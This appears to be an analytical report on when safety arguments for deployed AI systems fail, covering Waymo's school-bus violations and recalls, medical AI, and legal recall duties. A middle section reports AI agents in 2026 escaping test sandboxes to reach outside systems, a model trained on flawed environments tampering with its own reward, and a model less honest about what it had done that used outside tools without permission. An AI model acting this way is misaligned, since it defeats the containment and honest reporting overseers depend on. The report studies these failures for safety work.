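| Remote agents gave wrong answers | The question and answer in each case, and the agents' error rate on recorded scenes with known answers |
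| The cars met more buses | Violations per encounter with a stopped bus, before and after the repair |
| More violations came to light | A count for both periods from the same bus cameras, or from Waymo's own logs |

In December 2025, NHTSA requested the software version at each incident, the role of remote assistance, and the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025).

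### Signs of a second fault

Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault it repaired, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven remain unexplained. Atlanta's count begins in May, three months before the faulty release.

The Atlanta incident that prompted the first federal investigation also seems to have had a different cause. The car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus while children were getting off. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* (Korosec, 2025) reports Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. That problem would need a different repair from one where the car detects the signals but moves anyway.

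In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that the recall's explanation doesn't match the videos, because many of the cars never visibly stopped or slowed. The Austin district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also said some did not stop before reaching the bus.

Waymo's next step suggests that it saw room to improve how the cars recognise buses. In early December it took two cars to a school-district parking lot and spent four hours collecting data on seven buses of different makes. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed. The session could have taught Waymo a lot about the buses' light patterns, but a parking lot doesn't reproduce conditions in which other traffic partly hides a bus.

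A second fault therefore looks likely, and it may be older than the August release. Such a fault would also explain how the repair could pass its tests and still leave violations. If engineers tested only whether a stopped car stays stopped, they would not have tested a car that never recognises the signals.

### The wrong answer on 12 January

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary facts about one later violation. The board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate. On a clear, dry morning in Austin, a bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

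The car then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied.

The NTSB has not determined the cause. The agent may have had a poor view of the bus, or may have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was not loading. These causes would need different remedies, such as a better display or better training.

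But the incident already shows a limit of the November repair. The car stopped and waited for an agent's answer, and the answer was wrong. Repairing the driving software does not fix the assumption that people will answer correctly, and reinstalling the approved software would not have changed the agent's answer either.

How much this matters depends on how often the cars query agents and how often the agents are wrong. Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to a statement by its chief safety officer quoted in Education Week (2026). Suppose there are 5,000 a week, the cars query agents in about 2% of them, and agents wrongly report active signals as off in 1% of their answers. Agents would then answer 100 queries a week and cause one illegal pass, even if the software itself made no mistakes.

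The software also deserves some scrutiny, because it needed help to recognise strobing lights in daylight and good weather. Retraining the agent would not fix that weakness. If the operator improved only the software, the car would still depend on an agent whenever the software's confidence was low.

### Violations per encounter

The case for the recall query rests on NHTSA's statement that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date, quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. That majority doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the period after the repair was much longer. Austin's school year had run for 13 weeks by 17 November, and about 35 more school weeks, allowing for holidays, passed before the query. If violations had continued at the same weekly rate, 73% of them would have come after the repair.

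An example with invented numbers shows how most violations can follow a repair that worked fairly well:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| School weeks | 13 | 35 |
| Encounters with stopped buses per week | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Violations | 26 | 35 |
| Violations per week | 2 | 1 |
| Violations per 10,000 encounters | 5 | 2 |

Here the repair helped, and the risk in each encounter fell by 60%. But 35 illegal passes, 57% of the total, happened after the repair, and they could still make a safety claim about school buses false.

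Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing marks the actual totals as confidential. In December 2025 NHTSA asked Waymo for incidents from the previous three years. If the total includes those years, a majority after the repair is more worrying than if the count began later.

Austin's figures allow a better comparison because the district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. Before the repair, the cameras recorded 19 violations in about 12.5 weeks, which matches the rate of 1.5 a week that the district calculated in a letter cited by Quartz. From the repair to early March, the total rose by six citations in about 13 school weeks, or just under one every two weeks. If the weekly rate had not changed, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

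The repair, or the other improvements installed with it, probably did prevent violations in Austin. To confirm this, Waymo would have to show that its cars there didn't simply meet fewer buses. Nationally, the fleet was growing. The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles with this generation of the driving system, and a June recall listed by NHTSA (2026) covered 3,871, or 26% more. That growth could raise the number of violations by about a quarter if nothing else changed, but it cannot explain why a repaired car would pass a bus at all.

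Publicity may have raised the national count by improving reporting. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* says the district found its violations only after the Georgia case led it to review its footage. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* points out that reports in Atlanta depend on someone catching a violation as it happens. But better reporting is likewise a poor explanation for the later violations in Austin, where the same cameras covered the buses before and after the repair.

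Waymo's strongest figure is its more recent claim, made when the query opened, that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin had about 20 school weeks between then and November. At the rate that followed the repair, Waymo would have received about nine citations in that time. If it received none, something else probably changed after March, such as the software, the routes or the instructions to agents. The claim is good news about the cars' present behaviour, but it also suggests that the November repair was not enough.

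Citations are an incomplete measure because a robotaxi that illegally passes a bus that has no camera may not get a ticket. Waymo's logs would cover every city.

### Comparisons with human drivers

The dispute over whether Waymo's cars are better than people at stopping for school buses is also hard to settle without the number of encounters. Waymo claimed in December that its updates had made its cars better than human drivers at this, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman divides Austin's 24 violations at the time by about 200 Waymo cars and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. A commentary in School Transportation News puts the gap at 65 times.

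Both critics calculate violations per vehicle, but a taxi that works all day encounters far more school buses than a private car that is parked most of the day. If it encountered 12 times as many, Koopman's gap would disappear, though the other critic's would not. Waymo could resolve this by publishing violations per encounter for its cars and for human drivers on the same streets, but its public statements give only the conclusion.

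### What recurrence proves

A violation after a verified repair is strong evidence against the first diagnosis. Suppose engineers are 80% sure that they have found the only cause. If they are right, there is a 5% chance of another violation in the next two months, and if they are wrong, a 90% chance. When another violation occurs, Bayes' theorem gives:

```
(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9)  =  0.04 / 0.22  =  18%
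```

Their confidence should fall from 80% to 18%. But they can't tell from the violation alone what they missed, because a second software fault and a false assumption about remote agents would both make further violations likely. Further violations therefore don't prove that the safety argument is invalid. If one more bug caused every later violation, and the argument held once engineers fixed the bug, the diagnosis would still be a technical defect.

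Koopman calls the incidents a collapse of Waymo's safety argument. His best point is that Waymo's cars drove most of their more than 100 million miles on other software versions. Waymo's recall report supports this point because the company traced the fault to a single release. Experience with earlier versions could not show how that release would behave around a school bus. The later violations also cast doubt on Waymo's validation, which had approved the repair.

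Still, a false claim about school buses does not necessarily invalidate Waymo's other claims. The company told NHTSA that the cars' systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians kept working while the cars passed the buses. If that is true, the safety case can still rely on those systems, even though it can no longer rely on the cars stopping for school buses.

The recall query doesn't settle the question either. NHTSA opened it to judge whether the remedy was adequate and to identify the causes of the later incidents, not because it had found that the repair failed. It was still investigating on 20 November 2026.

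### The request to stop during school hours

On 20 November 2025 the Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA, asked whether Waymo had stopped or planned to. Waymo did not stop, and according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), it believed that its software fixes were sufficient.

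Waymo also pointed out that no collisions had occurred and that its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The injury figures cover all kinds of driving, so they reveal little about how safe the cars are around stopped school buses. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence, because even if one illegal pass in 100 ended in a collision, there would be about a three in four chance of seeing none in 30 passes.

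The district's request would have reduced Waymo's service by more than eight hours a day. Koopman suggests narrower restrictions, such as avoiding bus stops at their scheduled times or putting safety drivers in the cars. He argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from the operational design domain until it could show that the cars handled them properly. This would have protected children whichever explanation was correct.

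Waymo did restrict service over a different problem. After its cars entered closed freeway construction zones, it limited freeway driving until engineers could find the causes, according to its recall report to NHTSA (2026). It began to resume freeway service on 25 June 2026, after starting to install an update. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways because of a series of incidents in construction zones. Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide and filed another recall, for which it was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

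## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

During tests and training runs in the summer and autumn of 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reached external computer systems without permission. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by running programs.

Claude's faults in 2025 produced worse answers, but the models in the 2026 cases were becoming more capable. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives those growing capabilities as one reason for slowing down. An accuracy monitor would have shown nothing wrong and might even have shown an improvement. In reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, some models learn "reward hacking", or getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A model that does this successfully looks better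 to an operator who watches only the score.

### A closed environment and a model that keeps to its task

Evaluators switch off some of a model's safeguards to measure how good it is at cyberattacks. The argument that such a test is safe can rest on the assumptions that the test environment is closed and that the model will keep to its task even if the environment isn't closed.

Anthropic reported three incidents in July. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces them to a technical defect, a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment, but also blames two problems in the models' behaviour. The first is motivated reasoning. The models' instructions described the environment as simulated, and the models may have explained away evidence that it was real. The second is a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both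 problems in earlier reports on its models, so the assumption that a model would keep to its task was already in doubt when the tests ran.

Correcting the configuration closes the environment again but does not change how the model behaves when it has access. Suppose that a fault leaves the environment open in 1% of runs, and that the model goes beyond its task in 10% of the runs where it can. In 10,000 runs:

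| | Runs with outside access | Runs in which the model goes beyond its task |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty set-up | 100 | 10 |
| Corrected set-up, open in 0.1% of runs | 10 | 1 |
| Test that needs internet access | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The correction prevents nine of the ten incidents without changing the model. It does not help with a test that needs internet access or a released agent that customers use online.

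On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident like the one in the third row. Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so the fault can't have been a boundary left open by mistake. This is strong evidence against a purely technical diagnosis, but one incident with the model's cyber safeguards off doesn't show how often a model with safeguards would do the same.

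### Testing the explanation

At the end of August, Anthropic had not established how much of the July behaviour came from the misleading instructions. It did not know whether the models had realised that the systems were real, or had carried on regardless. Its researchers were rerunning the models with targeted changes to the environment and examining the models' internal states. The company also planned an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

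The reruns resemble a replay test in which the researchers change the surroundings and keep the model fixed. Suppose a model goes beyond its task in 40 of 200 reruns with the original instructions and in four of 200 with accurate ones. The misleading instructions would then explain most of the behaviour, but the remaining 2% would still amount to 200 incidents in 10,000 runs. If the count stayed near 40 with accurate instructions, rewriting them would not fix the problem.

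A model that recognises a test may also behave differently, either taking more care because someone is watching or taking more risks because nothing seems real. In its training guidelines, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. Without such a check, good behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence about behaviour outside it.

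### Faults in the training

The models' behaviour may have begun with a defect in training. RL training takes place in "environments", which are tasks with a scoring system. Some have faults that let a model score by cheating or make the task impossible to complete honestly. Anthropic has found that such faults contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In April 2026 it froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. Some flawed environments had stayed in training because human reviewers dismissed the automatic warnings as false alarms.

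To test the connection, Anthropic's researchers trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it, and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree.

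The researchers compared the model with an earlier version of it, so the result is good evidence that flawed environments can cause such behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the July incidents, because all 80 environments had flaws, whereas most of those in ordinary training presumably did not, and because another language model simulated the outside world. Anthropic claims only that flawed environments were probably part of the cause.

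Repairing a training environment doesn't remove behavior a model has already learned from it. If the approved model has that behavior, reinstalling the model brings the behavior back. Restoring an earlier version works only if developers kept one from before the model learned the behavior. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of reward hacking in Mythos Preview, discarded three days of training, and resumed from an earlier version after changing the environments. If the company had noticed only after training was complete, it would have had to discard far more work or find another way to remove the behavior.

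### Arguments that rest on what a model cannot do

Many safety cases for frontier models, the most capable AI models, argue that the model lacks a dangerous capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. If a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack, it matters much less whether it would try. The evidence consists of tests that the model fails, along with reasons to believe that the tests are no harder than a real attack and that the testers got the model to perform as well as it can.

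An improvement in the model can invalidate this argument even when every part of the system works as designed. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to complete a harmful task. If it succeeds at each step 50% of the time, it completes the task in about 0.1% of attempts. At 90% per step, it completes the task in about 35% of attempts. The improvement might come from making the model better at ordinary programming. The company then needs a new argument, unless it reinstalls the old model and gives up the improvement it wanted.

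The argument can also fail when the model hasn't changed. Stelling and colleagues say that improved scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work, may call for new safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay constant. The number of attempts also matters. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of failing every attempt in a test of 100, but it would succeed about ten times in 10,000. Anthropic says that cyber evaluations run many thousands of times.

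The claim that a sandbox will hold also depends on inability, because it assumes that the particular model inside cannot escape. A sandbox that is adequate for one model may therefore fail to contain its successor, even with the same configuration.

OpenAI's response to its unreleased model Astra shows how a finding about capability can change what a safety argument requires. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. It then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, in addition to the strictest security. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August because engineers had not yet moved them to environments that met the new standard. The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI was right not to wait for certainty, because wrongly assuming that Astra was below the Critical level could have harmed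 people outside the company.

Once a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to cause harm, it has to rely on other protections, which may weaken as models improve. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on models' alignment, their tendency to act as people intend, during training, so it relies heavily on sandboxes and monitoring. But more capable models need more secure sandboxes, and OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capabilities grow, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Developers can therefore start from evidence that these protections worked for the last model, but they need further evidence for the next one.

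### Corrections, pauses and a shelved release

The companies' responses fit the two diagnoses to different degrees:

| Response | Assumption it mainly addresses | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and corrects set-ups | The environment is closed | Running again by 31 August |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | Both | Most running again by 31 August |
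| OpenAI slows RL training in August | Both | Two-week pause over; largest planned run still on hold on 18 August |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models in September | The environment is closed | Pause described in the past tense by 1 December |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model keeps to its task | Still held back on 18 November |

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to check the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor the model as it works. Real-time monitoring helps whichever diagnosis is correct, because it can stop a model that goes beyond its task whether or not someone left the environment open. It limits the consequences of the behaviour but doesn't show that the behaviour has changed.

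In August OpenAI used its two-week pause to strengthen its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold so that it could also gather evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It would have had little reason to seek that evidence if it had thought the problem was only a configuration fault.

OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models in September after an agent in training reached a public chatbot. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, includes a section on resuming frontier training with stronger defences. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, but InfoCom reports that the company told TechCrunch the decision was independent of any security incidents. The delay isn't evidence of either a technical defect or an invalidated safety case.

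GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a problem with behaviour. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about continuing tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

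According to OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra was not among the models in the September pause, so closing the gap that let the other agent reach a chatbot would not have made Astra fit for release. OpenAI found the problem because it tested honesty and respect for limits separately from capability. It hoped to give the same base model more RL training, which might produce a better-behaved successor but would also require new evidence.

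### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already said that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and it counted training as part of development.

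*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes several checks that the proposal places on the people who write the safety case. A colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a "dissent report", which the training team has to answer. Senior managers then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

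The company must also have a plan for pausing every affected run at once if a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, might invalidate the safety case. Doubt about the safety case is then enough reason to stop, even if no agent has yet done anything wrong. This is more useful than pausing only after an incident, provided that somebody is looking for such problems and has the authority to act on them. The managers with vetoes work for OpenAI, which loses time and money whenever a run stops. The proposal would give auditors enough access to check the safety case, which matters most when a deadline is close.

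In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise earlier work on frontier safety cases for concentrating on the decision to deploy. In other industries, a safety case follows a system from early design until its retirement. Engineers consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A developer who tests a finished model and finds no problem has a weaker argument than one who can also show how training avoided the problem. Anthropic's experiment with the 80 environments supports this criticism because the behaviour it produced came from choices made long before any decision to deploy.

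OpenAI's proposal partly answers the criticism. It moves the safety case earlier, into training, but The Indian Express reports that the guidelines cover only the RL stage and not the use of models inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues object to separate safety cases for single stages because the stages affect one another. For example, a safety case for training might rely on the model having no internet access, which would not hold for a released agent that works online.

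By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, and it required a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before public release. Reviewers still have to check which assumptions from the previous stage remain true, and what evidence replaces those that don't.

### What would force an update

AI developers rarely specify in their written policies what evidence would make them revise a safety argument. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the published safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Seven companies scored 10% or less for committing to regular evaluations. Only Anthropic specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power that would trigger a new evaluation. The Korean company Naver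 promised a new evaluation every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

Ten of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for stating the assumptions behind their protections against loss of control. Google DeepMind's framework allowed for updates to safety cases if monitoring made them necessary, but the commitment quoted in the review does not specify which results would require an update. A company could monitor the right measurement and still decide after each bad result that no update was necessary. The scores reflect written promises and some subjective judgement, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score. But outsiders cannot use an unwritten practice to predict when a company will stop.

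OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to updating the document as its processes and legal requirements change, neither of which is a measurement of a model. The rules for reports on individual models are more specific. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must consider at least every six months whether to update the reports for its most capable models, and must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The requirement to revise is more important because six months is a long time at the current pace of development. For example, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

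According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in late 2026 that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI favours measuring capability by perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10.

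A perplexity threshold is harder to dispute than a phrase such as "if necessary", but it can miss important changes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. In the earlier example, such a technique might raise the success rate at each step from 50% to 90% without changing perplexity. The model would then complete the harmful task in 35% of attempts without crossing the threshold. A developer therefore also has to test the dangerous capability directly.

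## What each diagnosis requires of the operator

An operator who knows why accuracy fell has five main responses, listed here from the mildest to the most severe:

| Response | Diagnosis that justifies it | Evidence needed before full service | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the measurement | The labels or the scoring changed, and the system did not | Old predictions score just as low under the new rule | The analysts, plus someone outside the product team |
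| Roll back or repair | Technical defect | The replay test matches the approved version, and live accuracy recovers | On-call engineers for a rollback, the safety team for new code |
| Recalibrate or retrain | The context changed, but a model can still do the job | Tests of each affected safety claim on current data | Whoever answers for the resulting errors, such as a senior doctor |
| Restrict the operating context | The argument holds in some conditions and fails in others | Tests in the excluded conditions | A safety manager who has no sales target |
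| Suspend and rebuild the argument | The argument fails, and no workable restriction would save it | A reviewed safety case for today's context | Senior managers, with independent reviewers |

The milder responses are tempting because they keep the system running. Blaming the measurement is the most tempting, since it restores the old accuracy figure without any repair to the system. An operator who changes the scoring rule should report accuracy under both the old and new rules for a few months, so that the change doesn't conceal a real decline.

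Rolling back to the approved version is quick, but that version may be months old, and reinstalling it removes any security fixes released since. New code can pass validation without fixing the fault. Violations continued after Waymo's school-bus repair passed its validation, so the evidence for a repair should include results from live operation over a period long enough for the old fault to have reappeared.

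Recalibration can change the balance between missed cancers and false alarms, as it did when researchers raised the threshold in London. An engineer can calculate the new balance, but a doctor should decide whether to accept it.

A restriction is useful only if the operator can enforce it. To enforce a ban on driving in heavy rain, the operator needs a sensor that recognises heavy rain and somewhere for the cars to wait until the rain stops.

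Where the system's absence does little harm, one person should be able to stop it, but several people should have to agree before it restarts. A mistaken restart can injure someone, which is worse than losing some hours of service to a mistaken stop.

### Acting before the cause is known

A diagnosis can take weeks, and in the meantime the operator has to decide whether to keep the system running. The decision depends on how much harm the system could do if the safety argument has failed, whether anyone could undo that harm, and how much harm withdrawing it would cause.

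Imagine a group of hospitals with a model that looks for strokes on brain scans and moves those patients to the front of the queue for a doctor. Its accuracy falls. Staff put the chance of a harmless cause, such as a change in labelling, at 70%. They see a 30% chance that the safety argument has failed and the model is leaving stroke patients at the back of the queue. They can continue, restrict the model to hospitals whose scanners have not changed, or suspend it and read scans in order of arrival. The table gives illustrative numbers of patients seriously harmed by late treatment each month:

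| | Harmless cause (70%) | Argument has failed (30%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 2 | 20 | 7.4 |
| Restrict | 4 | 12 | 6.4 |
| Suspend | 9 | 9 | 9.0 |

Restriction comes out best, although it is the best option in neither column. If p is the probability that the argument has failed, the expected harms are:

```
Continue:  2 + 18p
Restrict:  4 + 8p
Suspend:   9
```

Continuing is best while p is below 20%, restriction is best between 20% and 62.5%, and suspension is best above that. Staff therefore don't have to agree on an exact probability. If one doctor estimates 25% and another estimates 50%, both should still choose restriction.

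Whether to suspend the system depends heavily on how much harm withdrawal would do. If reading scans in order of arrival harmed only three patients a month, suspension would be better than continuing once p exceeded one in 18, about 6%. The University of Michigan could pause its sepsis alerts with little apparent harm because they were catching few cases. Pausing a better model would have done more harm.

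By the same numbers, knowing the cause would reduce expected harm to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 9 = 4.1 patients a month, because staff would continue in the harmless case and suspend in the other. That is 2.3 fewer than restriction achieves without the diagnosis. A replay test that takes an afternoon should therefore start at once, whichever option the hospitals choose in the meantime.

Counting patients gives every harm equal weight, which suits this example because both mistakes delay the treatment of strokes. For a robotaxi company, suspending service unnecessarily leaves passengers waiting for a ride, while continuing to operate with an invalidated safety case may kill a child. The company can refund a ride but can't reverse a death, so it should give the death far more weight and restrict or suspend service at a much lower probability that the safety case is invalid.

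### Why retraining may not be a repair

Retraining replaces the model that the safety case describes. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues argue in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* that the old safety case may no longer be valid for the new model, because developers may be unable to predict how even a small change in the training data will affect that model.

A better average error rate after retraining is only weak evidence that a system is safer, because errors in rare cases may have increased. Suppose a model errs on 5% of common cases and 10% of rare ones, and one case in ten is rare. Its overall error rate is 5.5%. After retraining, it errs on 3% of common cases and 20% of rare ones, so the overall rate drops to 4.7% while errors in rare cases double. If the rare cases are children crossing a road, the company has made its cars more dangerous to children.

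Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests after retraining to show that the new version performs as well as the old one. The example suggests running them separately for every group that a safety claim mentions.

Another reason to rule out faults first is that retraining can fit the model to a defect. If dirt on a camera lens caused the fall in accuracy, a model retrained on the blurred images may recover its accuracy, then lose it again when somebody cleans the lens.

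Leaving the model alone can be riskier than updating it, however, and Bloomfield and colleagues advise comparing the two risks. They also suggest limiting an update's release at first, because its full effect is hard to predict. A limited release can be slow to reveal rare failures. Suppose the new version fails dangerously once in 10,000 trips, and the company installs it in 2% of a fleet that makes 100,000 trips a day. After five days those cars will have made 10,000 trips, and there is still a 37% chance that no dangerous failure has occurred. It takes about 15 days to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. During that time two versions share the road, so the company also has to show that they are safe around each other.

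### Which parts of the safety case to redo

Picardi and colleagues write that a retrained model currently needs a complete new assessment. In AMLAS, the method they helped develop, the assessment has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. They propose "transfer assurance", in which engineers redo only the stages that a change affects.

When a monitor raises an alarm, people who know the safety case work out which of its parts depend on what has changed, and record their reasoning. Picardi and colleagues do not expect software to do this. The team then decides whether to update the model, the safety case or both.

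One of their examples shows why the model may not need to change. Tests show that a vehicle's object classifier is right 87% of the time, and the safety case assumes that the vehicle meets the relevant object once in ten hours. On average, the classifier will then get one wrong every 77 hours:

```
(1 − 0.87) × 0.1 per hour  =  0.013 per hour
```

If the objects become twice as common, errors occur every 38 hours, even though the model and its accuracy are unchanged. To restore the old interval by retraining, engineers would have to halve the error rate by raising accuracy to 93.5%. They might find it easier to keep the vehicle away from places where the objects are common. Picardi and colleagues accept such a restriction as sufficient if the team also narrows the scope of the safety case.

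Applied to the six stages, their idea leads to roughly this division of work:

| What changed | What to redo | What may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| The objects are more common, and the model is the same | Scoping and requirements, then a comparison of the old test results with the stricter requirement | Most evidence about data, learning and deployment |
| The operator restricts use, and the model is the same | Scoping, with evidence that the restriction works | Most of the rest |
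| A new type of object appears, and engineers retrain part of the model | Requirements for the new type, collection and labelling of the new data, learning, verification and deployment | Evidence about the old data and the parts of the model left alone |
| Engineers retrain the whole model for the same context | Data, learning, verification and deployment | Scoping and requirements |

The third row carries the most risk. In transfer learning, engineers freeze most of a neural network's layers and retrain the rest. Picardi and colleagues hope that evidence about the frozen layers can stay in the safety case. But the retrained layers contribute to every output, so the model may give different answers about objects it used to recognise. Engineers can save effort on data collection, but they should rerun the old tests on the whole model.

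Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for assuring a partly retrained model. There is also no guidance on when to gather new data, add new labels or narrow the scope. For now, a decision to keep old evidence is a matter of judgement, and someone other than the person who made the decision should review it. The team also has to update the monitors, since a new model may rest on new assumptions. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that the organisation formally approve the revised safety case at the end.

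### What triggers a legal duty

Most legal duties begin with a fault in the product or a change to it. A change in the world can escape them when the product stays the same, at least until someone is hurt:

| Rule | Fault in the product | Change to the product | Change in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recall | Yes | Not by itself | Only if it exposes a safety defect in the vehicle |
| US change control plan for medical AI | No | Yes | No |
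| EU AI Act: substantial modification | No | Yes, if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | No |
| EU AI Act: monitoring and incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, if monitoring detects it or serious harm follows |
| EU code for general-purpose AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it undermines the risk justification |
| UN in-service monitoring of automated driving | Yes | Not by itself | Yes, if it leads to a reportable event |

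### Vehicle recalls in the United States

A US manufacturer must recall vehicles that have a safety-related defect or break a federal safety standard. In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) applied its authority over defects to automated vehicles. Under the bulletin's rule for software, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News (2016), a defect exists once the root cause of a hazard is known. A recall query, such as the one on Waymo and school buses, can only follow a recall.

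The legal meaning of "defect" is wider than the technical defects discussed so far because it includes defects in performance. A car that drives into floodwater can count as defective even though the flood is a change in the world, and Waymo recalled its cars for this. A recall therefore doesn't show which diagnosis is correct.

The San Francisco power cut is harder to fit into this law, because the problem was a shortage of staff to answer the cars' requests. The 2016 bulletin tells manufacturers to contact the agency about "other safety risks" that emerge after a period of safe operation. That wording could cover a staff shortage, but the bulletin is the agency's view of its powers, not a statute.

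A NHTSA order also requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, whatever the cause. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems between June and December 2025. By July 2026, the agency's contact with companies under the order, which also covers driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reports can reveal a changed context, but only after a crash, so they may never include a stationary car that delays an ambulance.

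NHTSA has more flexible powers over vehicles that it exempts from federal standards, for example because they have no steering wheel. It used to set fixed conditions for the life of an exempted vehicle, but it can now issue operating terms and revise them as the technology develops or safety problems arise. This would let it restrict a vehicle because the vehicle's surroundings had changed. Vehicles that meet the existing standards don't need an exemption, so these terms don't apply to them. In March 2026 the agency began work on performance requirements for all automated driving systems.

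### Planned changes to medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they carry. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

This makes recalibration and retraining easier to do properly, because the manufacturer has to choose the tests before it knows the results. But the plan deals with changes to the device. In Scotland, a scanner upgrade sharply raised the recall rate of the breast-screening model Mia, even though nobody had changed Mia itself. A plan could authorise a new threshold after such an upgrade, but someone would still have to notice that the model needed one.

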